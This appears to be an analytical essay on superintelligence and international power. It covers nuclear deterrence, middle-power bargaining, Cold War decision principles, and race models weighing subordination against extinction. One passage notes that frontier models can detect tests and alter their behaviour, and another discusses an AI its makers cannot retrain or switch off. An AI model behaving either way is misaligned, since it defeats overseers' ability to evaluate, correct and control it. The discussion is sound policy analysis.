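The 51% is weak evidence of how likely such a gap is, because Sytsma drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, which built an intelligence explosion into about five-eighths of the simulations. Roughly 78% of those reached the hundredfold gap, compared with 5% or 6% of the others. Someone who accepted the rest of the model but gave an intelligence explosion a 10% chance would put the chance of a hundredfold gap at about 13%.

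In these results, strong denial prevented about a quarter of the explosion-driven gaps when the follower acted early, about twice as many as when it waited for a fivefold gap. Denial requires the follower to control something the leader needs. The Netherlands could withhold chip-making machines, but most countries have nothing comparable.

Sytsma assumes that AI can fully replace human workers, but shows in an appendix that a decisive advantage is possible even if it cannot. Sytsma also assumes that alignment succeeds and that nobody misuses the AI or loses control of it. The simulations therefore describe the situation discussed here, in which AI works as its owners intend and one nation pulls ahead of the others. An estimate of the overall chance of this outcome would have to account for the possibility that alignment fails.

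A hundredfold income gap would not by itself make the poorer nation subordinate. Sytsma says that a decisive economic advantage need not bring the power to coerce. Americans already have more than 100 times the income of Malawians at market exchange rates, and Malawi still makes its own laws. But if a leading nation were 100 times as rich as a rival of similar population, 10% of its annual income would equal ten years of the rival's income, and it could spend that much on hardware every year. The rival's ability to refuse its demands would depend partly on whether that spending could produce a way to counter the rival's weapons.

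### Whether nuclear deterrence would hold

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in the 2024 essay series Situational Awareness that superintelligence would bring complete military dominance. His main analogy is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but an American-led coalition destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes the result to a lead of 20 to 30 years in technologies such as guided weapons and sensors. If superintelligence compressed a century of military progress into less than a decade, a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive.

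Iraq had no nuclear weapons, but a country that has them can deter a much stronger enemy if it would still have enough left after a surprise attack to destroy the enemy's cities. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could eliminate this "second-strike capability". Better sensors might find the country's submarines and mobile launchers, huge numbers of mouse-sized drones might sabotage its weapons, and robot factories might build thousands of interceptors for each of its missiles. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) adds that autonomous weapons could knock out command systems before anyone could respond.

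James Fearon, a political scientist, disagrees in a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). He argues that to escape nuclear deterrence, a country would need either a first strike that destroyed all the enemy's weapons or a nearly perfect defence. A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, trucks, aircraft and buried weapons almost simultaneously. Thousands of steps would have to go right, with no chance of a realistic rehearsal. The enemy could also add decoys cheaply. Cyberattacks might disable the enemy's weapons for a while, but the enemy could disconnect more of its systems from outside networks.

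Fearon considers a perfect defence even less likely, because nuclear weapons don't have to arrive by missile. A country that feared a missile shield could hide small bombs inside its enemy's territory, much as smugglers bring in drugs, or release underwater drones near the enemy's ports. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, Russia could keep its missile submarines in Lake Baikal. Fearon's only clear exception is an AI that could control the minds of an enemy's leaders or officers.

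A formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) helps to show where the two sides disagree. An attacker has reason to strike first only if the prize is worth more than

V* = (I + (1 − π)D)/π

where I is the cost of the attack, D is the damage from retaliation and π is the probability that the strike prevents retaliation. With I at 1 and D at 100, the prize must be worth at least 102 if π is 50%, about 12 if π is 90%, and only about 2 if π is 99%. Deterrence therefore fails only when the attacker is very confident. Aschenbrenner in effect predicts that superintelligence would push π close to 1. Fearon argues that no leader could know π was that high, because nobody can test a first strike. *Strategic Preemption* itself assumes that the winner of the AGI race would dominate its rival completely with no threat of retaliation, so its conclusions about the race depend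 on Fearon being wrong.

Fearon's reply is convincing for AI that improves existing weapons, but less so for a superintelligence several years ahead, because his countermeasures take time. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that strategic weapons systems usually take very long to change, and that a country might be unable to keep up if AI sped up the discovery of weaknesses. Fearon also doubts that anyone can usefully define an intelligence beyond human understanding. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, and repeat a comparison between people guessing what a superintelligence could do and gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

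Most countries would be exposed even if Fearon is right. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, including the two developer nations. Fearon accepts that AGI would make armies better at taking territory from non-nuclear opponents, and cites Azerbaijan, whose early use of drones helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. Japan, South Korea, Germany and Australia rely on the American nuclear umbrella, which can't protect them from the United States. Britain has its own warheads, but it mounts them on missiles from a stock it shares with the US Navy.

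Nuclear deterrence also protects only a country's most vital interests. North Korea's weapons make it very hard to invade, although its economy is tiny compared with those of the United States and China, but they don't give it access to anyone else's technology. France could threaten to retaliate against an invasion, but a threat to retaliate over a cancelled software contract would hardly be credible.

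### Leverage through dependence

A government might adopt a foreign company's AI because it works well. Modern Diplomacy's *Caught in the AI crossfire* (2026) describes a hypothetical Latin American country that runs its power grid, ports and soya exports on AI from large foreign cloud providers. The systems cut costs and emissions, and the country's engineers build everything else around them. During a later dispute or sanctions, the provider or its government restricts access to services or updates, and ships wait in port.

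The threat of losing access to AI may be enough to make a country comply with a foreign government's demands. Suppose AI from a foreign supplier adds 2% to a country's output, and the supplier's government makes a demand that would cost the country 5%. The country would do better to refuse and lose the AI. If the AI added 40%, the country would do better to accept, because it has come to rely on the supplier. The supplier's government may not even have to mention a cut-off, since officials who know that access could end will try not to offend it.

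Losing updates may be nearly as serious as losing the service. The power grid would keep running, but its operators would stop receiving fixes for flaws that newer models could find. Leicht, in *a roadmap for ai middle powers*, argues that middle powers need access to the best foreign defensive systems to be safe from AI-powered threats. A supplier could therefore expose a country to attacks by others by withholding updates.

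A supplier's power is limited by what its customers could use instead. A country that lost access to an American model could switch to a free Chinese one about eight months behind, if it had the chips to run it, and would lose only the difference between the two. Having two suppliers also limits the power of each, unless both want the same concession. Cut-offs hurt the seller too, but the government decides whether to impose them, and the company bears much of the loss.

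### Carnegie's four scenarios

Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace call the gap between the best AI and cheap alternatives the "frontier premium". They combine this premium with the speed of frontier progress to produce four scenarios for middle powers: Chokepoint World, Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage.

Chokepoint World, a scenario in which progress is fast and the gap is large, is the most dangerous for countries that don't build frontier AI. One company or a small group develops systems that others can't easily copy. Enormous amounts of computing power improve models dramatically, and the leading laboratories prevent distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. The United States keeps its lead in chips and pulls further ahead of China. As models gain stronger military and cyber abilities,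 US security agencies press for tighter limits on who can use them, and only some countries get access.

Chokepoint World also meets the main condition in Davidson's growth argument, because the leader has stopped others from copying. The economic and dependence routes would then reinforce each other. A country without access would grow more slowly, and the further it fell behind, the more it would give to regain access.

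The other combinations of speed and gap are less threatening. If progress is slow, a country that loses access has time to build or buy an alternative. If the gap is small, nobody can withhold much, though fast progress would still hurt countries that were slow to adopt AI.

Governments have to choose a strategy before they know which of these scenarios will happen. Winter-Levy most strongly recommends controlling something essential to the AI supply chain, which would help in almost all of them and help most in the worst. A few countries already have such control: the Netherlands through ASML, Taiwan through TSMC, which makes most of the advanced chips, and South Korea through Samsung. These advantages took decades to build, and Taiwan was already investing in semiconductors in the early 1980s. Leicht suggests looking more widely for bottlenecks, including industries needed to turn AI progress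 into real-world effects.

*The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) recommends that middle powers compete at adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies, where they could even lead. Adoption would make them richer, but by the arithmetic above it would also make a cut-off more painful. Adoption would be safer for a country that could switch suppliers or retaliate, and cooperation among middle powers might make both easier. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match the United States or China alone, but that together they can keep a meaningful choice. The Dutch and the Taiwanese would have more influence if they bargained together, though each would be tempted to accept a better private offer.

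### The Vassal's Wager

A country with little bargaining power might instead back one superpower and hope that it wins and then respects the country's sovereignty. This strategy is known as the Vassal's Wager. Chatham House notes that siding with one AI superpower gives a country the most advanced technology quickly without paying to develop it, and that this can be the most rational choice for a state with acute security threats or few technical skills. In return, the country may have to adopt the superpower's standards and values, and it has few options if the superpower's priorities change.

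A nation that backs a superpower in a race to superintelligence is betting on four things. The superpower must build superintelligence first, keep control of it, avoid a devastating war with its rival in the meantime, and leave its supporters free afterwards. Suppose the chances are 60%, 80%, 80% and 70%, each assuming that the earlier conditions hold. The chance that all four hold is then about 27%. These numbers are invented, but they show that fairly optimistic estimates for each condition can still give a low chance of meeting all four.

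The wager could still be a reasonable choice despite that 27%, because the country would face some of the same dangers anyway. An American AI that escaped control would threaten Poland whether or not Poland had backed the United States. The wager should be judged by what Poland's support changes. That support might slightly raise the chance that the United States wins and make Americans more inclined to treat Poland well. It might also speed up the race and make a loss of control or a war more likely, and if China won, Poland would have backed the losing side.

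The fourth condition is the hardest to secure. Before superintelligence, the superpower needs its supporters' chips, bases and votes, so it has a reason to keep its promises. Afterwards it may need none of these. A supporter would have no recourse against a broken promise, and a promise from the present government might not bind the next one. The supporter would still be subordinate even if the superpower treated it kindly for a century.

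### Davidson's plan for middle powers

Davidson proposes a more demanding bargain in a 2026 newsletter post for Forethought. The plan is mainly for democracies with some influence over AI, such as Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the countries of Europe. They would support the United States against China and, in return, insist on continued access to frontier AI and new military technology. Davidson doesn't recommend building their own frontier AI, because they would struggle to catch up.

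In the first stage, middle powers try to keep as much economic and military strength as they can while AI advances. They demand the same commercial terms American companies get and comparable access for their armed forces. They host secure data centres in exchange for guaranteed access, buy large stakes in AI companies, and use so much AI that cutting them off would be expensive for the seller. They also build factories, robots and energy supplies, which AI needs to affect the physical world. Those with a nuclear deterrent maintain it.

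Much of the gain from American AI will go to foreign customers if several American companies compete hard on price and the US government lets them sell abroad. This is because AI creates value only when people combine it with factories, skilled workers and business relationships, most of which are outside the United States. In Chokepoint World, neither the competition nor the government's permission is likely to last.

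The plan therefore relies on a threat that middle powers must be willing to carry out. If the United States refuses them access, they would turn to China and sell it the chips and chip-making equipment that now go to the United States. Davidson admits that this is far from anything their governments currently consider. Some of them would also struggle to make the threat credible. Taiwan could hardly supply the country that claims its territory, and Japan and South Korea depend on American forces for their defence. The Netherlands could make the threat more easily, but the United States could respond with sanctions.

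Even a credible threat would weaken over time, since a country with superintelligence might soon learn to make the chips itself. Davidson suggests that allies could lock in an agreement by demanding kill switches that would let them destroy American data centres if the United States withdrew access. Any American government would be reluctant to accept this, because a switch in another country's hands would permanently endanger the economy that depends on the data centres, and each additional holder would add a chance of theft or a mistake. The switches would also give the United States a strong reason to use its new technology to disable them before allies could use them.

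The second stage is a safeguard in case the first fails. Middle powers use their remaining leverage to ensure that American or Chinese superintelligence will refuse to help anyone attack them or override their sovereignty. The United States could still become far richer than everyone else, and its allies would remain relatively weak, but the allies' citizens could be rich by today's standards and govern themselves.

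Davidson argues that this need not be a large sacrifice for the United States, which has no great wish to conquer its allies. In exchange, it would get their economic cooperation and some assurance that they would not attack its data centres or threaten nuclear war. Davidson wants middle powers to start pressing now, because the best time to ask is while the United States still needs something from them.

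### Verifying an AI that refuses to attack

An agreement of this kind would be worth little unless the weaker countries could check it. The easiest part is inspecting how a company trained a model and testing whether it refuses to plan an attack on, say, Denmark. Even that is unreliable, because frontier models can often detect tests and, as Rendall and colleagues note, sometimes change their behaviour as a result.

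Inspectors would also need to know that the United States had no other superintelligence without the restriction. Miles Brundage describes possible methods in another chapter of the Perry World House volume. Few factories make advanced chips, so inspectors could count the chips and ask what each large group was doing. Special hardware could confirm that a model's properties had not changed, without revealing its secrets. But a country may control data centres on someone else's territory, and outside observation is unlikely to show whether chips are doing civilian or military work. Brundage notes that verification of earlier arms agreements took years of research and negotiation.

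Even if inspectors succeeded at all of this, the agreement could become worthless within days, because the United States could retrain the model, switch it off, train a stronger one or pass a law releasing the armed forces from the promise. To be binding, the restriction would have to survive all such attempts, including a military attack on the data centres. Davidson compares the problem to predicting who would win a civil war. Inspecting the software could not settle that, since the answer would depend on who controlled the robots and power stations and who had the army's loyalty.

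A restriction that strong would also conflict with efforts to prevent loss of control. An AI that its makers can't retrain or switch off, however hard they try, is very close to what people fear from a misaligned superintelligence. It might protect Denmark as intended, but nobody could correct any other mistake its designers had made. Weaker countries would reduce their risk of subordination but increase the risk of a catastrophe that everyone would share.

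Davidson accepts that many Americans would find it insane to transfer power to AI permanently, and thinks a gradual transfer is more realistic, in which AI that respects other nations' sovereignty takes over more and more tasks. There might then be no clear moment at which humans lost the ability to take power back. In the meantime, middle powers could make less ambitious requests, such as the right to see the written rules that govern AI inside the US government and a requirement that military AI obey international law. The United States could still break such rules, but it would have to change the AI first, and other governments might get some warning if they could see the rules.

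## Weighing subordination against extinction

A nation that races to build superintelligence before its rival makes much the same trade as one that asks for an AI nobody can retrain. It lowers its own chance of ending up subordinate and raises everyone's chance of dying. Whether that is worthwhile depends partly on how bad subordination is compared with extinction. The closer someone thinks the two are, the larger the risk of extinction they will accept to avoid subordination.

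### Whether subordination is a catastrophe

A subordinate nation might be richer than any nation is today. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, think that AI could make everyone rich enough to live in a way that today's billionaires would envy. They also point out that a country could come to dominate the others by claiming the solar system's resources without making anyone poorer. Uruguayans might then have cures for most diseases, short working weeks, and the same courts and elections as before, and never receive an order from the dominant country. Few Uruguayans consider it a catastrophe that the United States could already defeat their country in a war.

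The philosopher Philip Pettit's republican theory of freedom gives a reason to think Uruguayans would still lose something important. In this theory, people are unfree if someone else has the power to interfere in their lives at will, even if that power is never used. The usual example is a slave whose kind master never gives him an order. The slave does as he likes only because the master lets him, and he has to keep the master in a good mood. Under Pettit's theory he is unfree from the start, whereas if freedom only meant being left alone, he would be free for as long as the kindness lasted. Uruguay would likewise lose its freedom on the day another country became able to overrule it on anything, however generous that country was.

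Great powers have always been able to ruin small countries, but the power of one country over another is a matter of degree, and superintelligence could increase it. An invasion of Uruguay in 2026 would kill American soldiers and be expensive, other states could punish the United States for it, and American soldiers and voters might refuse to support it. A country with superintelligence and an army of obedient machines might face none of these limits. This answers the objection that Uruguay is already unfree because great powers can ruin it, and so has little to lose from superintelligence.

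The republican theory explains why domination is a harm, but it doesn't show how large the harm is. Most people who have lived under foreign rule have preferred it to death. Many others have risked their lives in revolts, but they did so with some chance of gaining freedom, which extinction would rule out.

People also fear domination because a cruel ruler may follow a kind one. This danger could be large even if the republican theory is wrong. If the dominant country had a 2% chance of turning cruel in each decade, the chance would be about 18% over a century and 64% over five centuries. So the case for considering subordination mild depends on the good treatment lasting, which subordinate nations could not ensure.

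### Nuclear war and Soviet domination

Philosophers made a similar comparison during the Cold War. Sinnott-Armstrong (1990), in *The Ethics of the Bomb*, describes its usual form. If the United States kept its nuclear weapons, there was a small risk of all-out nuclear war, but if it gave them up, there was a larger risk of Soviet domination. Most of Sinnott-Armstrong's students thought Soviet domination would be less bad than nuclear war for most of the world's people.

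Douglas Lackey tried to settle the matter by counting deaths, in an argument he first made in 1982 and summarised in *Immoral Risks* (Lackey 1985). He estimated that a nuclear war between two armed superpowers would kill at least 15 times as many people as a Soviet nuclear attack on a disarmed United States. Deterrence would therefore save lives only if it made war less than one-fifteenth as likely as such an attack. If the chance of an attack on a disarmed America were 30%, for example, the chance of war under deterrence would have to be below 2%. Lackey didn't believe deterrence reduced the danger that much, and concluded that it was wrong on utilitarian grounds.

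Lackey's ratio compares two kinds of war and leaves out the harm of living under Soviet rule. He considered nuclear blackmail separately and thought deaths mattered most. Someone who thought domination was a serious harm in itself could favour deterrence even if it reduced the danger by a factor of less than 15, because they would count a further harm from disarmament. Gregory Kavka and Russell Hardin criticised the argument, and Lackey replied in *Disarmament Revisited* (1983).

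Kavka defended nuclear deterrence with his Disaster Avoidance Principle, which applies when people can rank the possible disasters by severity and by likelihood but can't say how much worse or likelier one is than another. Under this principle, they should choose the policy with the lowest chance of any disaster. Kavka thought nuclear war under deterrence was less likely than Soviet domination after disarmament, so he favoured deterrence even though it carried more risk of nuclear war, the worse disaster.

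In *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations*, McMahan (1986) points out that this ranking isn't enough, because either policy could lead to either disaster. Suppose deterrence carried a 5% chance of war and a 3% chance of domination, and disarmament carried a 1% chance of war and a 6% chance of domination. War under deterrence would then be less likely than domination after disarmament, as Kavka assumed, but the total chance of disaster would be 8% with deterrence and 7% with disarmament.

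McMahan proposes a different principle. A policy that makes the worse disaster less likely is better, even if it makes the lesser one more likely, provided that the increase is not significantly greater than the reduction and there are no outweighing side effects. In the example, disarmament satisfies this principle because it lowers the chance of war by four percentage points and raises the chance of domination by three.

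Neither principle takes full account of how much worse one disaster is than the other. Kavka's principle would rule out a policy that lowered the chance of extinction by 10 points and raised the chance of a mild subordination by 11. McMahan's would permit that policy but might rule out one that raised the chance of subordination by 30 points instead, which would be worthwhile if extinction were ten times as bad as subordination.

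McMahan argues that nuclear war would be much worse than Soviet domination, even for Americans. Most people under Soviet rule found their lives worth living, and most Americans probably would too. A war would kill them regardless of what they preferred. It also wouldn't preserve freedom, because any government that emerged afterward would probably be authoritarian. McMahan adds that a citizen's willingness to die for the country doesn't justify risking everybody's death, since people who risk their own lives usually expect others to survive. These arguments apply at least as well to extinction by AI, which would leave no survivors.

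The comparison is less certain for future generations. McMahan thinks it is much more important that future people exist than that they live free of Soviet domination. But Soviet domination might well have been temporary, and the Soviet Union collapsed five years after his essay appeared. Subordination to a country with superintelligence might never end. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that whoever first settled other star systems could hold them indefinitely, because the systems would be easier to defend than to attack.

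The quality of life under domination matters more when the domination is permanent. A thousand generations of subordination would still be far better than extinction if people's lives were worth living, but far worse if they were miserable. McMahan's conclusion therefore applies to AI only if the dominant country would treat others tolerably well in the long run.

### How fear of a rival raises the danger

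How nations weigh subordination against extinction also affects how likely extinction is, because it influences how much risk they take. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows this with a model in which n teams, which can stand for nations, compete to build the first powerful AI.

Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. When μ is large, capability matters much more than skipping precautions.

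The payoffs express what each team wants:

- its own AI succeeds: 1
- a rival's AI succeeds: 1 − e
- a disaster happens: 0

The letter e stands for enmity, which ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out values above 1, which would describe teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory.

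In the simplest version, nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team lowers its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to the team and losing to an equally careful rival is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se and the team gains ε × se/μ. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case its lower safety level adds ε to the risk of disaster. The cost is therefore ε/n. Teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

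s = μ/(en)

The risk of disaster is then 1 − μ/(en) if μ is less than en, and zero otherwise. With two teams and μ = 1, the risk is 50% when enmity is 1, 33% when it is 0.75, and zero when it is 0.5. So in this version neither nation cuts corners if each thinks the other's success would be at least half as good as its own.

That zero risk depends on no team knowing who is ahead. Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the risk when teams know more, and their formulas give these results for two teams and μ = 1.

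| What the teams know | Disaster risk, e = 1 | Disaster risk, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Their own capability only | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% |

A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to make up for it. When everyone's capability is public, the leader takes risks if the next team is close behind. The United States and China are closer to this second case, because they can test many of each other's models and estimate the gap in months. They could therefore be pushed into a dangerous race even if each saw losing to the other as only half as bad as a disaster.

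With e at 0.5, adding a third team raises the risk from zero to 33% if no team knows any team's capability, and from 42% to 53% if every team knows every team's capability. A middle power that started its own frontier programme to avoid subordination could therefore increase the danger to everyone, including itself.

High enmity can come from ambition as well as fear. Suppose a nation values extinction at 0, life as it is today at 100, a rich but subordinate life at 110, and winning at 200. Subordination would leave the nation slightly better off than it is now, but by losing the race it would still lose 90 of the 200 points that separate winning from extinction, so e would be 0.45. The model doesn't distinguish a nation that dreads being dominated from one that very much wants to dominate, even though a promise of good treatment might reassure the first and would do little to restrain the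 second.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries and merging rival projects. A believable promise that the winner would leave the loser free should also help because it would make losing less frightening.

### When a leading nation would pause

Opponents of a moratorium on superintelligence often say that no country can risk stopping while its rival continues. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) test this claim with a model of two nations, each of which either races or pauses. A nation that pauses takes every precaution, so its safety level s is 1. A nation that races has an s of 0.85 and a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins. The 15% is a judgement based loosely on surveys of AI researchers, in which between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome that bad.

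For nations A and B, the expected payoff to A is

U_A = P_A × [s_A − (1 − s_A)C] + P_B × [s_B(1 − W) − (1 − s_B)C]

P_A and P_B are the chances that A and B finish first, and s_A and s_B are their safety levels. W is the winner's advantage. If the winner's AI is safe, the winner's payoff is 1 and the loser's is 1 − W, so the loser gets nothing if W is 1 and as much as the winner if W is 0. C is the harm each nation suffers if control of the AI is lost, whichever nation built it. Unlike Armstrong and colleagues, Roussel and colleagues allow a catastrophe to be worse than losing everything to a rival.

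If both nations make the same choice, the leader's chance of losing is

P_lose = 1/(1 + exp(Δ/σ))

where exp(x) means 2.718 to the power x. Δ is the leader's advantage in capability, and σ is the amount of uncertainty. When Δ is 0, the nations are level and each has a 50% chance. The larger σ is, the less a given advantage helps.

When its rival pauses, the leader should pause as well if

C ≥ W/(1 − s) × (1 − exp(−B)) × P_lose − 1

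Here s is the safety level of a racer, and B = (1 − s)/σ measures how much speed a nation gains by racing. With s at 0.85 and σ at 0.2, B is 0.75 and 1 − exp(−B) is about 0.528. If the nations are level and the winner takes everything (W = 1), the threshold is

1/0.15 × 0.528 × 0.5 − 1 = 0.76

If W is 0.7, the threshold falls to about 0.23. A nation that expects to keep something after losing will pause to avoid a much smaller catastrophe.

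The probabilities behind these thresholds are easier to interpret than the thresholds themselves.

| Result | Both pause | A races, B pauses | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wins safely | 50% | 58% | 42.5% |
| B wins safely | 50% | 32% | 42.5% |
| Catastrophe | 0% | 10% | 15% |

If A breaks a mutual pause, it lowers its chance of losing to B by 18 percentage points and raises the chance of a catastrophe by 10 points. Breaking the pause is worthwhile only if losing to B is more than about 57% as bad as a catastrophe, with both measured against a safe win. Armstrong and colleagues call this ratio enmity. In Roussel and colleagues' symbols it equals W/(1 + C), and both thresholds above, 0.76 and 0.23, correspond to an enmity of 0.57.

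The table also shows that what A should do depends on the choice of principle. If losing to B counts as a disaster, A's total chance of disaster is 50% when both nations pause and 42% when only A races, so Kavka's principle favors racing. McMahan's principle gives no clear answer, because it's debatable whether 18 points is significantly greater than 10.

Pausing is harder to justify if the other side is already racing. With the same values, C must then reach about 2.2 if W is 1, or 1.2 if W is 0.7. Between the lower and higher thresholds, each nation prefers to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. Roussel and colleagues call this Trust, because both would be better off pausing but neither can risk pausing alone.

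A clear lead changes the incentives. If Δ is 0.2, the leader has a 73% chance of winning when both nations make the same choice. With W at 1, it would join a mutual pause even if a catastrophe were no worse than losing. The follower would race unless C were at least 1.6, because it would probably lose if it didn't. If C is between about 0.7 and 1.6, the leader pauses and the follower races, so the world is still exposed to a catastrophe caused by the follower.

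In this model, one nation always wins the race to superintelligence eventually, even after a pause, and the loser is just as subordinate as if both had raced without pausing. A moratorium that prevented superintelligence for decades would protect both nations from subordination and extinction, although they would also give up the benefits of superintelligence. Nations that feared subordination should find such a moratorium more attractive than the thresholds suggest.

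Roussel and colleagues think governments are coming to see loss of control as a worse outcome, and cite open letters, opinion polls and new safety institutes. These mostly show that people consider a catastrophe more likely, not worse, but that belief would also favour a pause. If racing carried a 30% risk instead of 15%, the threshold for level nations with W at 1 would fall from 0.76 to 0.29.

### What a bystander nation should want

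Both models leave out nations that aren't in the race. Kenya has no chance of building superintelligence first, so it can only hope that whoever does will keep control of it. If both developers pause, Kenya is certain to get the safe loss. If both race, it gets the safe loss with 85% probability and a catastrophe with 15%. Kenya should therefore prefer the pause if subordinate life is even slightly better than extinction.

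The fear of subordination is a reason to race for a nation that develops AI, but not for Kenya, which would be subordinate to the winner either way. A Kenyan and an American could therefore agree on how bad subordination is but disagree about whether America should race, and both could be right about their own country's interests.

A bystander country might still care who wins. Suppose Poland assigns extinction a value of zero and prefers an American victory to a Chinese one. If the United States breaks a mutual pause, the chance of a safe American victory rises by 8 percentage points, the chance of a safe Chinese victory falls by 18, and the chance of a catastrophe rises by 10. With those figures, Poland should want the United States to race only if life under Chinese dominance would be less than about 43% as good as life under American dominance.

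McMahan's comparison of the superpowers suggests the difference is often smaller than that. He wrote in 1986 that many of the world's people might be no worse off under Soviet domination than they already were. The American government respected its own citizens' rights far more than the Soviet government did, but in his view it showed no more concern for people in its Third World client states than the Soviets did for people in theirs. He asked whether readers would rather be a dissident in communist Poland or have been one in Iran under the US-backed Shah.

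But American allies such as West Germany and Japan were much freer than the Soviet Union's allies in Eastern Europe. Taiwan has particular reason to think that it would do far worse under China than under the United States, because China claims its territory. The 43% condition is plausible for Taiwan and much less so for Kenya.

It may also be unfair to impose the danger of a race on bystanders. In a note on nuclear deterrence, Lackey calculated that the five countries practising it had 33% of the world's people. He cited the legal scholar George Fletcher's view that it is fair to impose a risk on others only if they can impose a similar one in return. Drivers endanger each other about equally, but countries without nuclear weapons couldn't endanger the nuclear powers similarly. The United States and China together have about 21% of the world's people, so an AI race between them would put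 an even larger majority at risk without its consent. The developers could reply that everyone stands to gain from AI, but a country such as Kenya has no guarantee of a share.

### Bargains before the winner is known

Two rivals might both prefer sharing the gains from superintelligence to gambling on winning them all. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that the United States and China could agree in advance that whichever built it first would respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Each would have a reason to sign, because a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources is worth more than a 20% chance of everything.

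This is because extra wealth matters less to people who already have plenty. Suppose a nation gains the same satisfaction from each doubling of its resources, and the winner of the race would get 99% of everything and the loser 1%. If the nation had an even chance of winning, it should accept any guaranteed share above about 10% instead of gambling. So two evenly matched rivals could agree on anything from a 10–90 split to a 90–10 split, and both would be better off.

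A deal is also possible when the odds are uneven. A weaker nation with a 20% chance of winning should accept any share above about 2.5%, and a stronger nation with an 80% chance should accept any share above about 40%. Even if each nation wrongly believed it had an 80% chance, their minimum demands would total only about 80%.

Leaders who want power for its own sake would be harder to satisfy. If twice the power is always twice as good, a guaranteed 20% of it is worth no more than a 20% chance of everything. If two such leaders each expected an 80% chance of winning, each would demand 80%, and no split would be acceptable to both unless they feared a catastrophe. MacAskill and Moorhouse partly answer this by arguing that if cooperation made the total much larger, a smaller fraction of it could still be more than a nation could expect from winning a destructive competition.

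A bargain would also weaken the incentive to cut corners. In Roussel and colleagues' model, guaranteeing the loser a good life reduces W, so a less severe catastrophe is enough to justify a pause. If the two nations agreed to divide everything equally whoever finished first, and both trusted the agreement, neither would gain by finishing first.

As with the Vassal's Wager, the winner would no longer need to keep its promise, so MacAskill and Moorhouse think the opportunity for an agreement ends once it becomes clear who will hold power. They see the same problem within countries. Almost every American might agree today that no small group should be able to seize the government, but people who later saw a chance to seize it would resist any restriction.

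Nations could instead divide some of the power before anyone wins. MacAskill and Moorhouse, like Davidson, want data centres in more than one country. They would also spread important parts of the chip supply chain across democracies. A country with superintelligence might still be able to seize or destroy them.

Kenya would have little to offer in such a negotiation. The United States and China would each trade a chance of winning everything for a guaranteed share, but Kenya has no such chance to trade. Those two countries could divide the world's power and resources between themselves and leave nothing for anyone else.

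Generosity would at least cost the developers little. If superintelligence multiplied the world's output a hundredfold, 1% of the new total would equal everything the world produces today, and sharing it could make everyone outside the two countries richer than they are now. But if the developers could stop the payments whenever they liked, the recipients would depend on their goodwill, like the slave with the kind master.

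## Harms that return to the developer nation or strike it first

A developer nation could suffer from a disaster outside its territory. It might lose customers and suppliers, refugees might head for its borders, the victims might take revenge, and the technology that did the damage might reach its own networks. A seizure of power within the developer nation, or an attack on it by a rival, could hurt it before anyone else.

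When harm is measured in money, a small amount returning to the developer nation can make a large difference. If a disaster cost other countries $1 trillion and the United States $44 billion, Americans would bear their full 4.2% share, and the unshared portion would be zero. For China, the loss would have to reach about $205 billion. But if the disaster killed 10 million people abroad, about 440,000 Americans would have to die for the unshared portion to reach zero, and lost exports would not cause nearly that many deaths.

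### Trade, refugees, retaliation and stolen tools

Harm abroad reaches the developer nation through trade when the stricken countries are large customers or make something it can't replace. Exports equal about 11% of American output and about 20% of China's, so if foreigners halved their purchases, the immediate loss would be roughly 5% of output in the United States and 10% in China. A crisis in smaller economies may do almost no damage. In 1998, during the Asian financial crisis, Indonesia's economy shrank by 13% while the American economy grew by more than 4%. A crisis in Taiwan would do much more damage because its chips are hard to replace.

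Finance can transmit losses between countries faster than trade can. Russia defaulted on its debts in August 1998, and within weeks Long-Term Capital Management, an American investment fund, nearly collapsed. Fourteen banks put in $3.6 billion to rescue it because they feared its failure would bring down other firms.

Few refugees reach countries far from a disaster, so a distant developer nation would feel little harm from refugee flows. By 2020 Turkey had about 3.6 million Syrian refugees, while the United States had resettled about 22,000 since the war began in 2011, or one for every 15,000 Americans. A catastrophe in Mexico would send far more people to the United States, and one in Vietnam or Myanmar would send far more to China. Even then, the refugees would bear most of the harm, and many would eventually work and pay taxes in their new country.

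Retaliation works best for countries that control something essential. In October 1973 Arab oil producers cut output and stopped selling to the United States because it was arming Israel, and within months the price of oil rose from about $3 a barrel to nearly $12. Countries outside the dispute paid the higher price too. Few countries other than the chip suppliers could do similar damage now. The victims would also have to know whom to blame, which is difficult if criminals used an American model from an unknown location.

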